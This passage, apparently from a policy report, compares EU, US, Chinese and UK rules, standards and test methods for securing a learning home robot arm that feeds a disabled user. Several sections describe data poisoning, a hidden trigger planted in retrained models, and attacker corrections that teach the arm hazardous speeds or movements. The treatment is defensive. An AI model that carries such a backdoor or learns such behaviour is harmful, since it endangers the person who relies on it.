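The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would close much of this gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the proposal would write cybersecurity explicitly into the general requirements for medical devices and require makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe cyber incidents. In a 2026 progress report, the Council of the EU said member states broadly welcomed the proposal but needed to work on it further. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The proposal will not be binding until both institutions agree on a text.

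Manufacturers assess most medical devices in the lowest risk class themselves, while higher classes require a notified body. For medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties also depend on whether outside assessment is required. A powered wheelchair usually belongs to the lowest class. If the home arm did too, its learned policy could be subject to neither a notified body's review nor the AI Act's duties on data poisoning.

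### US cybersecurity duties under section 524B

In the US, Congress made cybersecurity a statutory duty for many medical devices in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell one must:

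- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for researchers to report them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and release updates on a justified regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

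Companies must meet these duties, and the FDA (2026) issued its current detailed guidance on how to do so in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes the recommendations as non-binding but advises companies to check their practices against them. A company that ignored them would have to show the FDA in some other way that it meets its duties. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) also warns of a growing risk of enforcement under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for false claims on government money.

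Section 524B applies through the marketing application, so it may not cover devices that do not need one. Medical leg exoskeletons normally need FDA clearance, but simple eating aids are exempt. A company might try to classify the home arm as an eating aid. The attempt would probably fail because a learning robot differs too much from an adapted spoon, but if it succeeded, section 524B would not require the company to submit a security plan. The FDA's guidance, as reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, does cover exempt devices, but it only makes recommendations.

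A software bill of materials would help the maker find every arm that contains a flawed program, but it would not normally list the people who recorded the training demonstrations. To trace poisoned data, the maker would need a similar inventory of datasets, pre-trained models and contractors.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A company that changes a medical device significantly may need new FDA permission. This requirement suits devices that change rarely, but a company that retrains its model every month could always be waiting for approval. Congress therefore let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes before the company makes them.

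The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what such a plan for AI software should contain. The guidance is non-binding, and submitting a plan is optional. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, however, the company can skip a new application only for changes that follow it. The process has three parts, illustrated here with the home arm.

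1. **Describe the changes.** The company lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states whether each will happen automatically or need a person to release it, and whether it will be the same on every device. The home arm's maker could propose retraining the software that locates the user's mouth, and letting each arm adjust its speed between 0.10 and 0.25 m/s. The device must stay within its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to turn the feeding arm into a patient hoist.

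2. **Set out the method for making and testing each change.** The company explains where new data will come from, how it will keep training data separate from test data, and which parts of the model may change. It fixes the tests and pass marks in advance. For the mouth locator, it might require an average error below 5 millimetres and no error above 15 in the test set, which should include people who wear glasses or cannot hold their heads still. The method also covers how updates reach users and how the company will monitor them. If the new version fails, the company doesn't release it.

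3. **Assess the effect.** The company compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and what they do together. For example, if the arm takes a new picture every fifth of a second, it travels 3 centimetres between pictures at 0.15 m/s but 5 centimetres at 0.25 m/s. A mouth locator that is accurate enough at the lower speed may therefore be unsafe at the higher one.

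*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that companies can use these plans in all three main routes to market and that the guidance sets out when a change still needs a new application. A change to the plan itself will usually need one.

A change plan mainly addresses safety and effectiveness, and it could let an attack through. If someone poisoned the new recordings of users' faces, the retrained mouth locator could pass every test and still fail when the attacker's trigger appeared. The FDA can use the plan's data section to ask who can contribute recordings and how the company checks them. The agency should not accept a plan that describes the recordings only as "data from deployed devices."

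### AI Act Article 43(4)

Article 43(4) of the AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, however, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer determined the change and its effect on performance at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation, along with the technical measures that keep the system compliant.

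| | FDA change plan | AI Act Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker avoids | A new FDA application | A new conformity assessment |
| What it must settle in advance | Specific changes, test methods, pass marks and expected effects | Changes, resulting performance and measures for continued compliance |
| Who examines this for a medical device | The FDA | A notified body |
| Different learning on each device | Possible if the plan describes it | Not addressed separately |
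| Status | Optional plan under a binding statute | Binding rule for high-risk AI |

The FDA's approach gives companies much more guidance, because Article 43(4) does not explain how to test a future change. But a vague plan would be risky under either system, since regulators could later dispute whether it covered a particular change.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act will have little practical effect on medical devices for some time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the August 2028 start date applies to high-risk AI in regulated products generally. Article 43(4) is not among the few provisions of the Act that still apply directly to machinery, so a home robot arm that counted only as machinery would follow the Machinery Regulation's own rule on substantial modification.

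The proposed reform of EU device law would add a process closer to the American one. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, manufacturers could agree on change plans with notified bodies in advance, then make the approved changes without applying again.

### Learning that differs for every user

Both systems work best when a company trains one new model, tests it and sends it to every user. The home arm learns from one woman's corrections, so after a month no other arm behaves exactly like it. If 10,000 users each had a different version, the maker would have to run three million tests to test each version 300 times, and would have to start again after the next correction.

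The maker could instead ask for approval of a range of behaviour. FEAST's fixed limits show how this might work. Three speeds, the shortest and longest waiting times (5 and 100 seconds), and either none or one of the three extra steps would give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 7,200 tests. That is a lot of work for a small company but possible, especially if it ran some of the tests in simulation.

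Testing the ends of the range is reasonable for a setting such as waiting time, because 50 seconds is unlikely to cause a danger that neither 5 nor 100 seconds causes. This doesn't work for a VLA model with billions of adjustable numbers. A small change to those numbers can alter only the arm's response to one object, so testing extreme cases cannot rule out dangers in between.

An update can also pass a test based on average results while making the arm work less well for some users. For example, it might raise the success rate across all users from 90% to 95% but lower it to 60% for a woman with a tremor. For each user, the arm should therefore compare the personal version with the approved default and return to the default if the personal version does worse. The comparison must not rely only on ratings that the learning software or an attacker could influence.

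A predetermined plan suits personal learning if the arm chooses among a few settings that the maker has tested. Neither system is well suited to an arm that retrains its whole policy in the user's flat, because the maker could describe the training procedure in advance but could not predict the result for every user.

Even a well-chosen range for a setting doesn't show who changed it. An attacker who lengthened the waiting time to 100 seconds would stay within FEAST's limits but make a ten-minute lunch long and frustrating. The maker would still need secure logins and an easy way to undo changes.

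### When a learned behaviour makes a product defective

The rules described so far mostly apply before an injury or help authorities respond to one. They don't provide compensation if the home arm damages its user's eye. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *The regulation of consumer robotics*, 2026). The older rules, based on a 1985 directive, still cover products sold earlier.

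The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. It must also consider safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, and the particular needs of the product's intended users. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

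Suppose an attacker's ten corrections raise the home arm's speed to 0.36 m/s and the fork injures the user's cheek. The maker might argue that the arm was safe when it left the factory. The user's lawyer could reply that it was already defective, because nothing limited the speed it could learn and the maker intended it for someone who cannot move away. The user's case looks strong, though a court would have to decide it.

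If a defect also contributed to the user's injury, the attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability to her, but her own negligence could. The preamble gives the example of failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A court should be cautious about applying this to a user who postponed an update because the arm was feeding her.

A maker generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after sale if the defect resulted from software or updates still under the maker's control, or from a failure to provide updates needed for safety. The Cyber Resilience Act also notes that makers could be liable if a lack of security updates causes damage. Medical device makers face the same liability, although the act's update duties do not apply to them.

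The directive could also give the user access to evidence that she could not get under machinery law. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as records of who changed the arm's speed. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the arm was defective. Osborne Clarke lists other grounds for presuming a defect, including a breach of mandatory safety requirements and an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

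An attack on a learning robot may leave few traces that a user can find, and an injured person could hardly explain which of the several billion parameters in its control policy was wrong. Under these rules, a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. An intruder who filmed the user without causing such damage would not trigger liability under this directive, though the user might have a claim under data protection law. If the arm failed to deliver a meal, she would probably have to show that missing it harmed her health.

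Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, the user normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that may not be enough to give the user the new presumptions.

### China and the United States

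China has an information security standard specifically for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so following it is voluntary unless another rule or a contract requires it. A company that publicly declares its robots meet the standard can also be held to that claim. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the standard cannot by itself keep a robot off the market.

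Since 2021, China has legally required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, even if nobody has exploited them. In a case like Shark's, a researcher's private report would start the two-day deadline in China but would not trigger mandatory reporting in the EU.

The US has traditionally relied on general consumer law for robots that are not medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It might be interested in false promises like the one the Eiliko robot made when it told a reporter that her secrets were safe, although an outsider could read them. Companies must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial risk of injury, but this rule was not designed for cyberattacks. California requires reasonable security features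 in connected devices. If a device allows logins from outside the local network, a unique password or one the user must replace before first use meets this requirement.

The table compares the rules for a home robot that is not a medical device. It includes the UK, which has binding security requirements for connected products. Osborne Clarke describes these requirements as narrower than the EU's.

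| Place | Binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Reporting since September 2026, design and update duties from December 2027 | Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act |
| UK | Rules on default passwords, vulnerability reporting policies and information about updates | Security measures beyond the legal minimum |
| China | Reporting of vulnerabilities within two days | GB/T 45502-2025 |
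| US | General consumer law and some state security laws | Cyber Trust Mark, a federal security label |

China's two-day rule gives the authorities an earlier warning than the EU's, but it also leaves them with a list of flaws that makers have not yet fixed. A hostile insider or a state's own hackers could use that list to attack robots in people's homes. The EU's narrower rule carries less of this risk because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw reported as actively exploited. Under the EU rule, national security teams can also delay sharing a report more widely when doing so would be dangerous.

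## Standards and proposed compliance checks

EU machinery law requires the home arm's maker to protect safety-critical software from corruption, but that requirement is too general to test directly. An engineer needs to know which file to alter, how to load it and what the arm should do next. Makers usually look to technical standards for these details.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) distinguishes regulations, which an acknowledged authority sets, from standards, which panels of experts usually write to help manufacturers prove compliance. Certification is an independent body's decision on whether a system complies, which the paper describes as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate for the home arm would mean that an independent body had checked it against a list of requirements, so the certificate's value would depend on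 how good those requirements were.

A good requirement specifies how to test it. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018) gives each check an objective, a rationale and a method. In one check, the assessor determines whether the robot examines its critical components and acts if any are missing or modified, because tampering could make the robot injure people or damage property. For the home arm, the engineer could change one number in the speed controller's program and try to install the modified program. The arm would pass if it rejected the file, kept feeding the user while running the old program, and logged the attempt. A second engineer should be able to repeat the test and get the same result.

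Even harmonised standards are voluntary, according to slides from Spain's workplace safety institute, INSST. But makers have a strong reason to follow them. According to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a maker that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform with the law's essential requirements. That presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses, which matters a great deal for systems that learn.

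### What four standards ask of a learning robot

| Standard | Scope | Status | Main security demands | Learning after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Published in 2025 | Cybersecurity as far as it affects robot safety | No dedicated rules |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots in the 2014 edition, service robots in its planned successor | Researchers still cited the 2014 edition in November 2026 | Little on attacks in the 2014 edition, which deals mainly with physical hazards | The 2014 edition treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard but has no dedicated rules on learning |
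| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Published in several parts | Secure development, access control, integrity and updates | No dedicated rules |
| prEN 50742 | Machinery under the new EU regulation | Final draft, in voting in October 2026 | Protection of safety functions, secure interfaces, logs of interventions | No clause devoted to it |

None of these standards fits the home arm well. ISO 10218 excludes medical robots and aids for people with physical impairments, and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 excludes medical devices. An engineer can still use parts of both. Part 2 of ISO 10218:2025 includes the contact limits previously published separately in ISO/TS 15066, and ISO 13482 has a companion report on test methods. *ARC-2* (2026), a compliance proposal for robots, still refers to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, so a maker should check which edition applies before paying for tests.

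*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) argues that UK workplace regulators would cover a personal care robot in a care home, but that the same robot has no regulatory oversight in a private home. The claim about private homes is too strong, because general product safety law applies in both settings and the UK now has binding security rules for connected products. However, nobody visits private homes to inspect the robot, as an inspector can in a care home.

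IEC 62443 has the most developed security requirements of the four. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops and maintains its products, part 4-2 covers individual components, and part 3-3 covers whole systems. The series defines four levels of protection, from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources. IEC 81001-5-1, a closely related standard for medical software, would suit the home arm better than part 4-1.

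These rules work well for software that the maker releases, including a retrained policy. They are less useful when the user corrects the arm at lunch, because no new software is released. An access control test would confirm that her account may change the arm's speed, but would not detect that ten permitted corrections in a row had brought its speed to 0.36 m/s.

### The European draft on corruption

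prEN 50742 comes closest to the duties in the Machinery Regulation. National electrotechnical committees received the draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), for comment in December 2025. By 5 October 2026 a final draft was with the national standards bodies for their last vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Even a successful vote will not create a presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites the standard.

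Makers can choose between two approaches. Approach B builds on IEC 62443 and suits companies that already use it. In Approach A, meant for all other companies, the maker lists the software, signals and interfaces that its safety functions depend on, then rates how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker would need to be and how much time the attacker would have. The maker uses these ratings to assign each safety function a level from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3, for a highly probable or almost certain attack.

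This gives makers a reason to isolate safety functions. If the home arm's speed controller accepts a new limit only when a therapist turns a key on the arm, it is less exposed to attack than one that takes limits from a phone app, and should need fewer digital defences.

The draft also makes the logging requirements more specific. A maker must explain how to read the logs, and if it uses a binary format, it must document the format well enough for someone else to write a converter. Where a digital record isn't reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace it.

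The draft leaves gaps for robots that learn. It covers interfaces to external services but not the services themselves. The home arm's policy runs on a distant server, so an attacker who replaced the policy there could control the arm's movements even if the maker had secured the connection perfectly. Other laws may cover the server, but a test under this standard would not.

CENELEC's draft also assumes that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". This makes sense for a packaging machine, one of the worked examples IBF Solutions describes, because the blade is already in the risk assessment and an attacker only makes an injury more likely. It's less convincing for an arm that can learn. If the maker assessed only feeding and fetching, an attacker who taught the arm to reach behind the wheelchair and pull at a breathing tube would expose the user to a hazard missing from the assessment.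 The assumption holds only if the maker assesses everything the motors could do to the person in the chair, including movements it never intended to teach.

The most important gap is legal. The catalogue entry for the draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), links it to section 1.1.9 of Annex III and to points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, which deal with malicious attempts and logs. It does not list point (d), which limits what a machine may change during its learning phase. A manufacturer could therefore follow the finished standard completely and still have to show by other means that the arm cannot learn a hazardous speed.

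Standards for the AI Act may eventually help assess AI systems. A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, names one draft, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, as a future basis for such assessments. AESIA's separate cybersecurity guide offers non-binding recommendations until harmonised standards are ready.

### The Spanish proposal for robot knowledge

Rodríguez Lera, Pita Lorenzo and colleagues in Spain have tried to fill part of this gap. Their 2025 paper, *Aportes para el cumplimiento del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689 en robótica*, analyses security tools for advanced robots and proposes a basic set of them, with special attention to the robot's knowledge base, the store of facts and rules it reasons with. For the home arm, the knowledge base might hold the location of the evening tablets and the steps for serving lunch.

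The paper's practical case examines how a robot manages this knowledge and defines ten criteria for evaluating it. The criteria are meant to ensure compliance with the AI Act and reduce risks when people and robots interact. Most security standards start from networks and software files, so criteria that start from the robot's knowledge are useful. A case like this can show that assessors can apply the criteria, but testing whether a robot that meets all ten is harder to attack would require attacking one that does and one that doesn't.

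The paper's legal premise, that robots with AI face stricter security requirements than automated robots without it, is out of date. The AI Act's strict duties depend on whether a system is high-risk, and *ARC* (2026) explains that working near people does not by itself make a robot high-risk. Since July 2026, most of those duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The criteria could still be good engineering even where the Act doesn't require them.

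*Cumplimiento del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689 en robótica y sistemas autónomos*, a follow-up review by team member Pirta Lorenzo (2025), covers 22 studies and shows more clearly what existing tools can do.

| Tool | What it does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Security Framework | Guides a security audit from hardware to applications | No risk templates for robots that plan and reason |
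| SROS2 | Encrypts ROS 2 messages, authenticates programs and limits their access | Does not explain why a model chose an action |
| Wazuh | Collects and compares logs from robots | Does not link a network incident to a failed task |
| SealFSv2 | Stores settings and models so that tampering leaves evidence | Cannot tell whether an entry was true when somebody stored it |

The last limitation is an inference from how such storage works, and the others come from the review. Pirta Lorenzo also found no standard library that signs or encrypts a robot's planning files as they change, which leaves the plans open to manipulation. The review found no automatic tests that attack a learned model when a company deploys it, and no safe fallbacks for a poisoned model.

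The review's percentages deserve less weight than its list of gaps. It reports that about 40% of the solutions explicitly address transparency and 30% allow intervention after a failure, but these are shares of a small set of papers rather than of robots on sale. The review also gives the number of records it started with as 243 in one place and 365 in another.

For the home arm, the gaps suggest four tests. They are illustrations, separate from the ten Spanish criteria.

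1. Change one step in the "serve lunch" file and restart the arm. It should reject the file.
2. Ask who supplied the entry about the evening tablets. The arm should name the source and the date.
3. Delete that entry and ask for the tablets. The arm should ask for help, not guess.
4. Give an investigator the logs from a wrong delivery. She should be able to trace the movement back to the entry that caused it.

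### Recommendations with and without tests

The UK-RAS Network's white paper, by Marchang and colleagues, is broader and less technical. It makes six recommendations for care robots: build in security from the start, do the same for privacy, make the robot transparent and auditable, balance security against response time, keep protection from becoming a burden, and develop new rules.

The evidence for the proposed checks comes from a literature study, a workshop with 28 participants and a survey of 30 members of the public. All 30 respondents agreed that a care robot must be secure and protect privacy, but the questions were leading. In one, respondents read that a care robot "will never hurt or harm you" and had to say whether they would prefer it to a human carer. In a later one, they read that intruders could turn an unsecured robot into a weapon. The more informative result is that 23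 of the 30 would use an insecure robot reluctantly, as little as possible, or not at all, though the home arm's user may not have that choice.

Elsayed argues from a threat model rather than a survey, and a maker can place its checks at the model's four trust boundaries. Elsayed also observes that voice systems seldom check whether a command makes sense in context. One test for this would be to ask the arm for the evening tablets twice in an hour.

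| Source | Main contribution | Support |
|---|---|---|
| UK-RAS Network | Six design and policy recommendations | Literature, workshop and survey, with no technical test |
| Elsayed | Threat model with four boundaries to protect | Argument and judged risk ratings |
| Rodríguez Lera and colleagues | Security tools and ten criteria for robot knowledge | Analysis and one practical case |
| Pirta Lorenzo | List of gaps in existing tools | Review of 22 studies |
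| ARC | Compliance credentials and metrics for robots | A proposal for testing and comment |

The lists are based mostly on argument, but some of the safeguards they call for have experimental support, such as the network protections that Mejía and colleagues tested on a robot dog. The advice on transparency has much less support. Perfect records don't stop a robot from hitting someone, although they may prevent a second injury.

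The call for new rules has been partly met since 2023. *ARC* proposes its own compliance scheme, in which a robot could present credentials as proof of its status, but does not specify who may issue, suspend or revoke them. Whether the home arm's user could trust such a credential would depend mostly on who holds these powers.

### A short compliance file for the home arm

A compliance file should link each threat to a repeatable test. The invented example below could support a conformity assessment, but a manufacturer would need far longer technical documentation. The speeds are those used earlier for the home arm.

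| Threat | Possible harm | Safeguard | Test | Evidence kept | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's phone connects | Fork hits the user's face | Pairing needs a button on the arm | Try to connect without the button | Test record, log of refused connections | New app, radio or account system |
| **Changed setting:** app requests 0.60 m/s | Harder impact | Separate controller caps speed at 0.25 m/s | Send the request and measure the fork's speed | Account, requested speed, measured speed | Any change to the cap, the fork or the user's ability to move away |
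| **New demonstration:** carer shows the arm how to bring a hot drink | Scald from an early release | Hold the recording apart and train a copy | Compare the old and new policy on fixed cases, including a turned head | Recording, contributor, both sets of results | New object, task or path |
| **Model update:** maker sends a retrained policy | Wrong medicine, or a backdoor | Signed file, staged release, locked dispenser | Run every fixed case, then a short check with the user's settings | Model fingerprint, data sources, all failures | Every update |
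| False note about tablets enters memory | Wrong dose | Pharmacist confirms medicine changes | Put the note in a leaflet and ask for tablets in a later session | Source of the entry, refusal or confirmation | New program or person can write to memory |
| Attacker blocks the cloud link | Missed meal | Basic feeding mode on the arm | Disconnect the network halfway through a meal | Time without food, steps to recover | New function that depends on the cloud |

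The response to a changed setting depends on whether it keeps the arm within the range the maker has tested. If a carer raises the arm's speed from 0.20 to 0.23 m/s, the arm stays within that range, and a log entry is enough. If the therapist raises the speed cap from 0.25 to 0.30 m/s, the arm's kinetic energy at full speed rises by 44%, and the maker should repeat the contact tests.

Software could detect some of these changes automatically. A developer's forum post, *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, describes a tool that compares a robot's setup with an approved baseline. In a test on simulated hardware, the setup no longer matched the baseline after somebody switched the motion controller. The developer makes no claim about physical safety. The idea would suit the home arm, as long as an attacker couldn't also edit the baseline.

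A new demonstration can affect more than the movement it shows. Training on the hot drink, for example, could change how the arm handles soup, so the fixed test cases have to include the old tasks. A maker might collect ten demonstrations and test them together, but if the new policy failed, the maker would need the separate recordings to find out which one to remove.

Of the changes in the table, a model update takes the longest to check. Suppose the maker has 12 fixed test cases and repeats each one 25 times. At two minutes a run, the 300 runs take ten hours. This is manageable on one arm in a laboratory but impractical in every customer's kitchen. At home, the arm could run a few checks with the user's own settings and keep the old policy if any failed.

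Ordinary logs can also fail to show when a robot still receives movement commands but its physical motion no longer matches them. *runtime_integrity*, a software package for mobile robots, checks for this mismatch. Its developer offers this as evidence for an audit and does not claim that it makes a robot compliant. The speed row in the home arm's file therefore needs both the requested and the measured speed.

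Somebody should review the file after certain events, even if the arm hasn't changed and every fingerprint still matches. For example, a researcher may publish a new attack on the same public model, or the user may lose the head movement she relied on to press "stop".

### Objections to certification

A certificate applies to the version tested, but a home robot arm may have changed a month later. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that conformity assessment should move towards continuous testing, with a defensive AI agent that keeps probing a robot or fleet using current attack methods. In its case study on a Unitree G1, the defending agent spotted suspicious Bluetooth setup messages, changed the fleet's encryption keys and contained an attacking agent in under eight seconds, before the attacker gained control of the robot.

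That is evidence that such a defence can work, and it goes beyond the earlier proposal by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. But it uses the same family of tools from Alias Robotics, and a successful response to one attack can't show how often the defender would act on a false alarm. Changing a whole fleet's keys by mistake could leave many people unable to use their robots.

An assessor can certify the parts of a robot that stay fixed, such as the speed controller, and the procedure by which everything else changes. Assessments under IEC 62443-4-1 already cover a company's development process, not just one release. Certifying both works for speed and force, but less well for choosing medicine, where the maker has to keep testing.

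Companies can also substitute paperwork for testing, since it may be easier to write "the model resists poisoning" than to poison a copy of the model and check the results. Automated compliance checkers may make this worse. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) warns that a checker that omits cybersecurity or data governance may steer users away from the safeguards the Act is meant to trigger.

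Documents are still necessary, because without them nobody could repeat a test or trace a bad update. An assessor could ask for the failed runs as well as the successful ones, since a maker that has never seen a failure probably hasn't tested thoroughly. The assessor could then pick a few runs from the file at random and repeat them on a robot arm bought from a shop.

The cost objection is harder to answer. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside assessment costs €60,000. A company that sells 5,000 robotic arms can recover this by adding €12 to the price of each, but a company that sells 50 must add €1,200. This is a problem for assistive technology, where a device may suit only a few hundred people. If a small maker stops selling its arm because of the cost, its customers lose a useful device without becoming any more secure.

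Sharing compliance work would help makers of assistive arms. AFM, a Spanish machine-tool association, describes a joint project based on IEC 62443, led by an organisation that had already run a certification pilot with four manufacturers. Makers of assistive arms could share test cases in a similar way, or buy a speed controller that another company has already certified. Public funding for the first assessment would be reasonable where the market is very small. These measures would not justify skipping the basic checks, since testing whether a stranger's phone can move the fork costs little.

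Finally, a log kept to investigate attacks can also expose the user's private life. At two corrections a meal and three meals a day, the home arm would log 10,950 entries in five years. Even without pictures, a burglar or an abusive relative could use them to learn when she eats, when her carers come and when she is probably alone.

The UK-RAS Network recommends pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes that a key can reverse. This protects people in a large database, but in a flat with one user and two carers, anyone who knows the household could guess who is who. It is better to record less and restrict who can read it. The arm could log changes to settings, memory and software without keeping video of meals, and encrypt the entries before they leave the device. After an incident, the user or someone she has chosen could release the relevant days to an investigator. If the maker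 held the only decryption key, it could read her routine at any time, and she would need its permission to find out who had changed the fork's speed.
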